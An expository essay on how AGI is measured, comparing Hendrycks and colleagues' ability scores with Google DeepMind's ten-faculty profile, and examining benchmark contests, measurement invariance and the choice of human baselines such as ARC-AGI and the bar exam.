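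However, the score depends on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people would arrive at different totals, and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. The points also come in large blocks. Induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, is worth 4%, and GPT-5 received 2%. A harsher or more generous grader could change the total by two percentage points with that one decision.

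A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from sight and hearing. GPT-4 scored zero on both because it could process neither images nor sound. Reasoning contributed seven points and mathematics six. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The scores of zero for long-term memory storage come from tasks in which a system must learn something and use it later. For example, a user might ask for the ending of a story they discussed the day before, or expect the system to keep following a correction without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues call the lack of this ability a form of amnesia, because the system has to relearn the context in every interaction.

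In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models released that year. In 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within twelve months, mainly because of problems with memory, hallucinations and visual reasoning. Someone would have to grade GPT-6 Astra to find out which of these problems remain.

### When one strength covers for a weakness

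Hendrycks and colleagues think current AI uses its strengths to make up for serious weaknesses, which makes those weaknesses harder to see. They call this a capability contortion. Similarly, a person who can't form new memories may still get through the day with a good notebook.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A programming assistant that can't remember a project can reread all of its code before each answer. They argue that this is inefficient and expensive, that very long inputs can overload a model's attention, and that the method fails when the work builds up over days or weeks. Their other example is search. A model that misremembers facts can look them up and give better answers, but this hides its inability to recall reliably what it learned in training and its lack of a store of its own experiences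 that it can update.

A workaround may succeed on the test and fail on other tasks. But people use workarounds too, and few would think less of an accountant for keeping a ledger. If a system that rereads its notes did a month-long job as well as one that remembered, an employer would have little reason to care about the difference. Testers could settle part of the disagreement by increasing the delay between learning and recall until the notes stopped working, if they ever did.

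Until then, the total depends heavily on how the grader treats workarounds. A grader who accepted saved notes as memory, and found them good enough for every storage task, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 67%.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists what a system should be able to do and leaves open how it does it, so a system would get credit for what it does with a notebook. Burnell also led a 2023 analysis that found three factors in the scores of 29 language models.

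They call their abilities faculties, and treat eight of them as basic.

| Basic faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
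| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks |

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once. Burnell and colleagues think a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

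A system's ability profile gives, for each faculty, the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms, without combining the faculties into one total. The sample should represent adults who have finished secondary school. The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems, so it proposes a measurement but doesn't show how close any real model is to AGI.

The plan has five rules for tasks. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a cause. Developers should not be able to see the test items in advance. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy for people to the limits of human ability, because machines fail some tasks that people find easy. They should also vary in format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower every score.

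Targeting is probably the hardest of these rules to follow. None of the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues checked with ADeLe measured only the abilities its makers said it measured. Burnell and colleagues admit that the faculties they list overlap, and that learning may be difficult to separate from memory. They suggest looking for failures that only one of the two would cause. For example, a system that can recall old facts but not update them has a learning problem, while one that learns a fact and later forgets it has a memory problem.

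Keeping test items private conflicts with having outsiders check them, because every outsider who sees the items could leak them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of one solution. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations would test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside an encrypted environment, so that developers couldn't later use the items to prepare a model for the test.

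A system's tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory for history. Burnell and colleagues still want to test the whole system, because its parts are hard to separate and the model alone would not represent what people use. They say that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the history test then measures search skill in people as well.

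### What the contest produced

Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, though many were public and therefore open to contamination. They found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, for tests of these four abilities and executive functions. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the best two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026, to submit their work.

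One of the four top prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes how the test checks whether a model can judge its own confidence, and then whether it declines to answer when unsure. The winners tested eight models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. Checking both is useful because a model can learn to say "I'm not certain" as a stock phrase.

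*Turn Bench*, which won a prize for executive functions, began with the same concern. One of its two designers explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that he first wanted to make models bet on their answers. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer costs nothing. Answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so if a model bets sensibly, its choice shows whether its confidence is above or below that figure. He set the idea aside and built simple games instead. In some of them, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, a small Claude model recognised that it had been a mistake to build a farm that could no longer be finished in time, but decided that it had to finish the farm anyway.

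In the other games, the player must discover which creatures beat which in battle. All five people who tried these games found them trivial, while some leading models struggled. Five testers are far from the representative sample that DeepMind's plan requires. Anyone can play the games online, so future models may also learn from them. The designer doubts that success in such games carries over to real work. He also points out that a model could score low because the instructions failed to bring out its best performance.

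Another entry tested planning by asking models to draw up staff rotas with between 105 and 3,360 shifts to fill. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes how an optimisation program found the best possible rota for each problem, so that every answer could receive a mark from 0 to 100. Because a program generates the problems, a tester can always make new ones, which limits contamination.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
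|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

The benchmark's creator thinks it isolates planning. The scores also fit the simpler explanation that the large problems involve more work. Zhou and colleagues warned about this amalgamation. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.4 on small and medium problems but better on large ones, so the two models probably differ in more than one ability.

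The contest also drew complaints. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, a site about software tools, reports that readers of the forum Hacker News thought another top entry was obviously AI-generated. Even if they were right, a machine-written test might still be a good one.

New tests for some of the gaps now exist, but a test needs much more evidence before anyone can treat it as a measure of an ability. For example, a benchmark on Kaggle checks in five ways whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, describes it as "not a validated metacognition scale". Google has continued to use contests. In November 2026, Kelly (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, announced another Kaggle competition and a set of 544 prompts to test how reliable models are.

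### Where the two lists differ

The lists from Hendrycks's group and Google DeepMind each have ten items and cover much of the same material, but they divide it differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A full component | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | A full component | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | A full component | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
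| Working memory | A full component | Part of executive functions |
| Sight and hearing | Two components | Parts of perception |
| Learning and remembering | One component for storage, one for retrieval | Two faculties, learning and memory |
| Attention | Only in small tasks, such as scanning a picture | A full faculty |
| Planning | 1% of the total, within reasoning | Part of executive functions |
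| Understanding other minds | 2% of the total, within reasoning | Part of social cognition |
| Knowing one's own limits | Mostly through avoiding hallucinations, 4% | Metacognition, a full faculty |
| Bodily movement | Left out | Part of generation |
| Speed | A full component | Outside the list, but measured for every faculty |

These choices could change how a system is judged. Suppose a model knows a great deal, writes well and is excellent at mathematics, but plans badly, misjudges people and never notices its own mistakes. Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, the strengths would count for 30% of the total score and the weaknesses for less than 10%. In DeepMind's profile, the same weaknesses would appear in three of the ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that their list does cover social skill, because that skill also depends on common sense and on reading faces,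 which they test under other headings.

The lists differ partly because they rest on different evidence. CHC theory grew out of factor analysis, which can find only abilities in which people differ. If every healthy adult could do something equally well, their scores would not vary and no factor would appear, however badly a machine did it. Burnell and colleagues also used laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can identify a process that everyone shares. But their list has less statistical support. CHC's broad abilities come from hundreds of sets of test scores, while Burnell and colleagues call their ten faculties a hypothesis and say researchers still need to show how each affects real work.

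They left speed off the list because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They still consider it important, since a self-driving car must identify hazards in time to avoid them. They also don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, because people disagree about what counts as good creative work and because much of it may be intelligent behaviour in general. Both groups exclude touch and smell from their detailed lists.

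### When equal ability gives unequal scores

Both schemes compare machines with people, and this assumes that a given score means the same thing for each. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they check for it before comparing groups of people. A test is invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of every score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

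The vertical bar means "given". Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to should not change our prediction of their score.

For example, suppose two pupils are equally good at mathematics, but one has only recently started to learn English. They attempt a word problem, and the chance of success follows the same kind of curve as in ADeLe, with a steepness of 1. Both pupils have a mathematical ability of 1, but because of its wording, the problem has a difficulty of 0 for the native speaker and 2 for the newcomer. Their chances of solving it are 73% and 27%. A teacher who saw only the results would think the newcomer was worse at mathematics. Invariance fails when people of equal ability can expect different scores. Two groups can still have different average scores without violating it, because they may really differ in ability.

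Psychologists usually check for invariance in stages. They ask whether the tests cluster into the same abilities in each group, then whether each test depends on its ability to the same degree, and then whether equal ability gives the same average score. Machines may fail at the first stage. Ilić and Gignac planned to group the scores of 591 models into four human abilities, but could not get that grouping to fit. This is only a hint, because they used AI benchmarks and did not give the same items to people. A proper check would require giving the same test to many people and many unrelated models, and few models are unrelated.

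Even without a formal check, we can see that some familiar tests are unlikely to be invariant. In a digit span test, a person repeats a string of digits that the examiner has read out, and most adults manage about seven. A language model can consult the digits in its context window at every step of its answer. An examiner would reject the result of a person who had written the digits down. Repeating a thousand digits shows that a model can copy accurately from a long input, whereas it would show that a person had an exceptional memory. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both received full marks for working memory with text but did poorly with sounds and pictures.

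Reaction time measures different things in people and machines. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to respond to a light, and the delay depends on the eye, nerves and brain. A model's delay depends on the chips it runs on, the distance to the data centre and how many other customers are using it. Moving the same model to faster chips would raise its speed score without changing its answers. Slowness can even be a sign of ability in machines, because reasoning models often do better by working through more steps. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for simple reaction time, but it is hard to say what ability that score measures.

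Published test items favour machines, because a model may have read the items, the answers and an explanation of what the examiner is looking for. Psychologists have used Raven's matrices since 1938 and a well-known card-sorting test since the 1940s, and both have appeared in many articles. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones. If a model's score fell from 90% to 60% on reworded items, a tester would have good reason to distrust the first figure. But rewording doesn't remove a model's knowledge of how the test works, and a person who had learned this from the examiner's manual would not be a suitable candidate.

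Whether these failures matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. If a firm needs software that can copy long strings of digits, a test of copying digits is ideal, however the machine does it. Invariance is essential when a tester treats the score as evidence of working memory and expects the machine to do well wherever a person with that score would.

### Three clinical tests and ten models

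Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use with patients and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, 9 people took the text version of one test and 11 took the other two. The models are no longer among the strongest, but the study shows how the format of a test can change a comparison with people.

One test used puzzles based on Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. Haznitrama and colleagues prepared 140 picture puzzles and 200 equivalent ones made of text symbols. They argued that both versions measure fluid reasoning, because it doesn't depend on whether a problem comes as words or pictures. In the multiple-choice text version, people solved 43% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for GPT-5, 56% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Grok 4 Fast. People had solved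 81% of picture puzzles in an earlier study. The models generally did worse on pictures than on text.

People therefore seem to find the pictures easier, while models find the text easier. If both versions measure the same ability, at least one of them can't be invariant. The best models appear to reason better than people on the text version, but most of them appear to reason worse on the picture version. The human figures come from different studies, one with only nine people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Answer format also mattered. When the models had to write the missing piece instead of choosing from eight options, GPT-5's score rose to 61% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 39%.

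The test of spatial working memory hides a token in one of several boxes. The player opens boxes until they find the token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. The easy version has 8 boxes, and the hard one has 12 boxes and two tokens. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the share of guesses that were avoidable mistakes, such as reopening a box the player already knew was empty. Someone who finds every token but makes avoidable mistakes in a tenth of their guesses scores 0.9.

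Normally the player has to remember which boxes they have opened. A language model keeps nothing between turns unless the software sends it the history, so Haznitrama and colleagues included all the earlier moves in each prompt. They say the player then no longer has to hold information in memory but still has to use it. People scored 0.90 without the history and 0.98 with it, so most of the difficulty for them was remembering. Several models scored near zero on the hard picture version even with the full history. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text contained no new information.

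In the remaining test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so someone who takes eight guesses scores 0.63. Even a perfect player can't score 1 every time, because they usually have to make a mistake to discover that the rule has changed. People averaged 0.78 without a record of their moves and 0.84 with one. The models did better on this test than on the others, and more of them reached the human range. The weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it, or went back to a rule that had already failed.

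Some models also scored inconsistently across identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs, so a single run could have made its working memory look weak or strong. Burnell and colleagues list this randomness among the main sources of uncertainty in a profile, along with poor tasks and tasks that measure the wrong thing.

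Haznitrama and colleagues then tested whether the versions of the tests that were hard for people were also hard for models. The typical rank correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5 reached 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.79, but the other eight models were near zero or negative. An average score would not show this difference. The figures are rough because there were so few people and versions, but they give some reason to doubt that a human-like total on such tests comes from human-like abilities.

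### Abilities that people don't have

A list of human abilities can leave out things that machines do differently from people. Language models take in text directly, without seeing letters on a page or hearing them. Burnell and colleagues added a category called text perception for this, because human psychology has no equivalent. They point out that the process loses information, which shows in models' trouble with spelling. Human tests could therefore overlook a machine's unusual strength or weakness because psychologists have had no reason to look for it.

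Burnell and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think that some human abilities may turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and are certain that AI will develop abilities that don't fit their list. They already know of two, generating images directly and perceiving distance with lidar, which uses reflected laser light. They reply that the list is a starting point that later versions should extend. For text perception, they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

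Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that their definition is deliberately about human-level AI. They don't expect one system to combine the best skills of every educated person. They also warn that workarounds can make machine intelligence look too uneven to study systematically, even though a list of basic abilities would show where the weaknesses are.

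This is a good defence if the aim is to find out whether a machine has human abilities, but a much weaker one if the aim is to find out what the machine can do. GPT-5 received all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would score no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence and AI that can run its own research as separate concepts, each of which would need its own test.

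The *Turn Bench* designer raises a more basic doubt in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. He thinks it odd to credit language models with cognitive abilities, because he regards these as skills of a mind and doubts that the models have one. In his view, machine and human intelligence look alike from the outside but work differently. Burnell and colleagues avoid this dispute by describing only what a system accomplishes. But to predict how the system will do on an untried task, a tester still needs some reason to think that its successes on different tasks are correlated, as they are in people.

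## Which people a machine should be compared with

Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Other writers use experts, the best person at each task, or all of humanity. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed.

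### Five standards

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the two most demanding standards for comparing machines with people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one that would equal the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

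| Comparison | Where it comes from | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Everything such adults can usually do across ten abilities, for a score of 100% |
| A representative sample of adults | Burnell and colleagues | Beat the median person on all ten faculties or, for a much stronger result, 99% of people on each |
| Experts in each field | OpenAI's Charter, if "humans" means the people who do the job | Do better than they do at most economically valuable work |
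| The best person at each task | Good's "ultraintelligent machine" | Outdo the best mathematician at mathematics, the best diplomat at diplomacy, and so on |
| All of humanity together | Bostrom | Match what everyone can achieve jointly |

Good and Bostrom were describing something beyond AGI, so a machine could reach AGI by the other definitions and still fall far short of theirs. A machine that met the expert standard would also have a breadth no human has ever had, because nobody is an expert in tax law, plumbing and cardiology. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of breadth "economy-level AI" and exclude it from their definition.

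Small changes in wording greatly affect experts' forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same surveys, experts gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116.

Many well-educated adults would fail the "well-educated adult" standard, because it requires all ten abilities in the same person. Suppose that 90% of them could do everything required in each ability, and that the abilities correlate 0.5 with one another. Only about 60% would pass all ten.

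The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues against comparing machines with individuals, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. That is a good reason not to conclude that a machine that outscores one person on an exam has outperformed a hospital or a university. But language models also draw on collective knowledge, since they learn from text that millions of people wrote, so a person working alone without a library may be the wrong comparison for them.

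### How few people are above the median at everything

Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median on any faculty as a sign of significant weakness. Most people score below the median on at least one faculty, so by that rule most people have significant weaknesses.

If ten abilities were independent, the chance of being above the median on all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities correlate positively, so the real chance is higher. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which is the same for all ten abilities, and a specific part, and that all these parts are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. Any two abilities then correlate 0.5. Someone is above the median on an ability when its specific part is larger than minus the general part, so to be above the median on all ten, all ten specific parts must be larger than minus the general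 part. Minus the general part follows the same bell curve as the specific parts, so each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The chance of being above the median on all ten is therefore 1 in 11.

Even if every pair of ten abilities correlated at 0.8, which is higher than most estimates for people, only about 23% of people would be above the median on all ten. A machine that is above the median on all ten has more even abilities than most people.

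Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but not necessarily of all ten together. A system just above every median would match on all ten only the people who are below the median on all ten, which is again 1 in 11. The other ten would each beat it on at least one faculty. To match half the sample on all ten, a system would have to be at about the 86th percentile on each.

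Their higher mark is the 99th percentile on all ten, and they say a system that reached it could match almost anyone in the sample. If scores on any two of the ten had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 100,000 would reach it. They add that even a good sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability, so such a result would need more scrutiny.

Averaging people causes the opposite problem. The average of many uneven profiles is flat, because one person's strength in memory cancels another's weakness. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use groups of people as the baseline because "no single person is equally good at everything." They call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the group's pattern. Hardly any individual would be smooth in this sense. With the same correlation of 0.5, about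 one person in 8,000 would be in the middle third of the population on all ten abilities. An ordinary person's scores vary by most of a standard deviation from one ability to the next, so a fair test of whether a machine is unusually uneven would compare its spread with the spread within individuals.

### How baselines go wrong

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 forerunner of the test that GPT-6 Astra took, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people took part in the initial human testing of the private tasks. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, later gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 online workers.

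| Who attempted what | Human score |
|---|---|
| Two testers, private tasks | 97% and 98% |
| People in an earlier study, 40 of the easier public tasks | 83.8% |
| Online workers, 400 harder public tasks, three attempts each | 64.2% |
| The same workers, first attempt only | 47.8% |
| Share of those 400 tasks that at least one worker solved | 98.8% |

In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 88% with far more computing power. It did much better than the average online worker and much worse than the two testers. The task sets differ somewhat in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but whether o3 outperformed people clearly depends on which people it is compared with.

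The 98.8% is the share of tasks that at least one person in the group solved. About ten people tried each task, and if each had a 64% chance of solving it, the chance that all ten would fail is about 1 in 28,000. Tasks vary in difficulty, so a few were solved by no one, but the group could reach 98.8% without any one person scoring near it. A machine that has to match this figure is being compared with the best of about ten people on every task.

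Chollet and colleagues give a similar figure for the successor test, ARC-AGI-2. They say that people solved 100% of it, meaning that at least two ordinary members of the public solved each task. They had dropped candidate tasks that fewer than two people could solve. On the remaining tasks, 66% of individual attempts succeeded, so a machine scoring 75% would be ahead of the average attempt but 25 points short of the reported human level. Selecting tasks this way is reasonable for a test meant to find things that are easy for people and hard for machines, but it leaves out puzzles that people find too hard.

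Effort also differs between studies. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 plus a possible $1 bonus, and 242 of the 946 people who worked on the harder tasks didn't finish. The average score would be 55.9% if all the missing answers were counted as wrong and 68.9% if they were all counted as right. Chollet and colleagues paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct task. Nobody offered both groups the same tasks, so the effect of the money is unknown.

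A baseline also needs the right standard deviation, because a z-score divides by the standard deviation across people. To illustrate their method, Morris and colleagues take Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, subtract the workers' average of 64.2% and divide by 22.8 points. The result is −1.02, which they say corresponds to the bottom 16% of people. But in the study by LeGris and colleagues, 22.8 is the standard deviation across tasks, which measures how much the puzzles vary in difficulty. Across people, 16.7% solved none of the tasks they tried and 33.8% solved all of them, which implies a standard deviation of at least 33 points. The z-score would then be about −0.7 or closer to zero. The correct figure can't be calculated from the published summaries, because each person had only five tasks and some of the larger spread is luck.

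The same example compares the model's mathematics score with those of "expert" contestants and its puzzle score with those of online workers. Morris and colleagues say the example is only illustrative. But if both scores had been compared with those of ordinary adults, the mathematics score would have looked much higher and the model more uneven.

The bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify, shows how an unrepresentative comparison group can inflate a reported result. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score at the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this figure matches a comparison with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and these repeat candidates score much lower than candidates in general.

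| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | Near the 90th | – |
| July candidates | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time candidates | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| Those who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

Anyone asking whether GPT-4 could write like a practising lawyer needed the last row.

People and machines may also receive different instructions, and treating them equally can still be unfair to one side. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) compared them on tasks with a few worked examples and with none. Models trained to follow instructions behaved much like people when given examples, but fell short without them. To keep the comparison equal, the study gave each person a single question and put the qualifying questions after it, so that no one could learn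 from them. The paper acknowledges that this is a contrived situation, because psychologists often give people practice trials first.

*Think Fast* (2026) measured how long tasks take people, in order to describe what models can do in terms of human time. Its human data came from volunteers found through the researchers' professional networks. They made 733 attempts, and only the 495 successful ones counted towards the times. Suppose two people solve a problem in 4 and 6 minutes and a third gives up after half an hour. The recorded time is 5 minutes, even though the third person never solved it. Volunteers from professional networks may also be unusually able. If they average half a standard deviation above the population mean, a machine that matches the typical volunteer is at the population's 69th percentile rather than the 50th.

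Small samples add error even when the people are typical. If nine people take the test, as in one of Haznitrama and colleagues' comparisons, and the machine is truly at the median, its estimated percentile has a standard error of about 17 points. With 100 people, the standard error is 5 points. Testing whether a machine has reached the 99th percentile takes many more people, because a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten above that percentile.

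Some test makers decline to give a human score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, sets its pass mark by what the work requires. It estimates the expertise and time each task needs but reports no human pass rate, because the rate would depend on how experienced the people were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and there is no standard for any of these. This is a sound policy for judging whether a spreadsheet is good enough to use. But it leaves open whether a human professional would usually pass, and a reader who sees a machine fail half the tasks may wrongly assume that people would fail fewer.

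Reporting how people were tested would help more often than refusing to compare them with machines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to describe how they recruited people, how much time those people had and used, and how their test differed from the machine's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. With these details, readers of the bar exam result could have seen the problem themselves.

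### Whether an uneven machine can be general

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't settle how to judge a machine that is far above people at some things and far below them at others. In a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) say they think such a machine can be generally intelligent and that current language models are. In an account from their university, the University of California San Diego, Johnson quotes Chen as saying that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, "but no individual human can do that." The group weighs evidence of intelligence in three tiers, much as we do when judging people. The first is holding an ordinary conversation, the second is winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is making revolutionary discoveries, which few people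 ever do. They placed the leading models of early 2026 in the first two.

They also argue that particular failures, such as stating falsehoods, don't disqualify a machine, since people have false memories. They say the same about lacking a body, because Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody doubted his intelligence.

The 1-in-11 figure supports Chen's side against anyone who demands human-level performance at everything, since most people would fail too, but it doesn't show that every kind of unevenness is harmless. At a correlation of 0.5, someone of average general ability is typically at about the 14th percentile on the worst of ten abilities, which is weak but workable. Only about one such person in 9,000 would have an ability at least three standard deviations below the mean. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term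 memories, a much deeper gap than most people have in any ability. Chen's side can answer that some people with severe amnesia also can't form lasting memories, yet they reason and converse well, and few would deny that they are intelligent. That seems right about intelligence, but many of those people can't live alone or hold a job. A machine with a deep gap may therefore be intelligent but still unable to replace a person.

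Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. A month later, Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reported his view that developers must fix "jagged intelligence" before they can reach it. His usual example, which Firstpost quotes, is a model that excels at olympiad problems but "still makes simple mistakes in high school maths". Developers have since replaced the models he was describing, but the example explains why even ability across tasks might matter. We can safely trust a person who wins an olympiad medal with school algebra, because human abilities are correlated. An employer who assumes the same of a machine without such correlations will misjudge what it can do.

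Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a mistake no human would make is still only one mistake. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and a creature immune to them could find our errors ridiculous, but we don't take those errors as proof that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", strong and weak in unfamiliar places, so they don't treat a single absurd failure as evidence against generality or a high IQ score as evidence for it. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a model over one bad answer, but it is a weaker reply to Hassabis if the failures are frequent. A tester can check how frequent they are by giving the olympiad model several hundred school problems.

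Uneven ability is also a bigger problem in machines than in people, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same items. Colleagues in an office rarely all have the same weaknesses, so they can cover for each other.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues reject humans as the standard for general intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality by what people can do and then name humanity as its best example, which is circular. Evolution made us good at what survival required, and in their view we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but an ordinary computer program plays far better, so they consider him good at chess only by comparison with other people.

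Hassabis answered an earlier version of this argument, which LeCun had given on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He calls brains general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He also finds it more impressive that people, who evolved to hunt and gather, invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

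Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both arguments apply too widely. Given unlimited memory and the right program, an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's argument depends on the claim about learning to distinguish a brain from a laptop. And if every finite system is specialised, as LeCun's side says, then "specialised" no longer distinguishes a chess program from a person who can cook, argue and learn chess. The remaining difference is one of degree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality as the range of goals a system can achieve across a range of environments, and they think no neutral weighting can reduce that range to a single number.

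Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the concept of AGI with that of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. They say this is easier to assess because a tester can measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is an advantage over a list of current skills, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important and which humans the system must exceed.

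Alison Gopnik argues that abilities work against each other, and she told Scientific American that similar limits apply to machines. Her objection casts doubt on any rule that demands strength in every ability. Goldfeder and colleagues make a related point from ecology, where a species suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them.

The positive manifold, the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others, seems to contradict her but doesn't rule out trade-offs within one mind. Families with larger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, although each family has to choose how to divide its budget. Abilities could likewise compete inside every person and still correlate across people, because some people have more capacity to divide among their abilities.

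Her opponents' best reply is that a machine's budget can grow. A developer could improve both abilities by building a larger model or by combining a fast learner with a careful planner in one system. Human society does something similar by including both children and adults. To test whether the trade-off also exists in machines, experiments would need to hold the budget fixed and train one ability at the expense of another.

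Testing the same few thousand people on all ten abilities could narrow the rest of the disagreement, because researchers could then count each person's weak abilities and measure how weak they are. If the number and depth of a machine's gaps fell within the range of, say, 95% of these people, it would be uneven in an ordinary human way, and Hassabis's complaint would be much weaker. If its worst gap were deeper than almost anyone's, Chen and colleagues could no longer defend it by pointing out that nobody is good at everything. Studies that give each person only a few items can't support this comparison, because they provide an average for each test but no complete profile of anyone.

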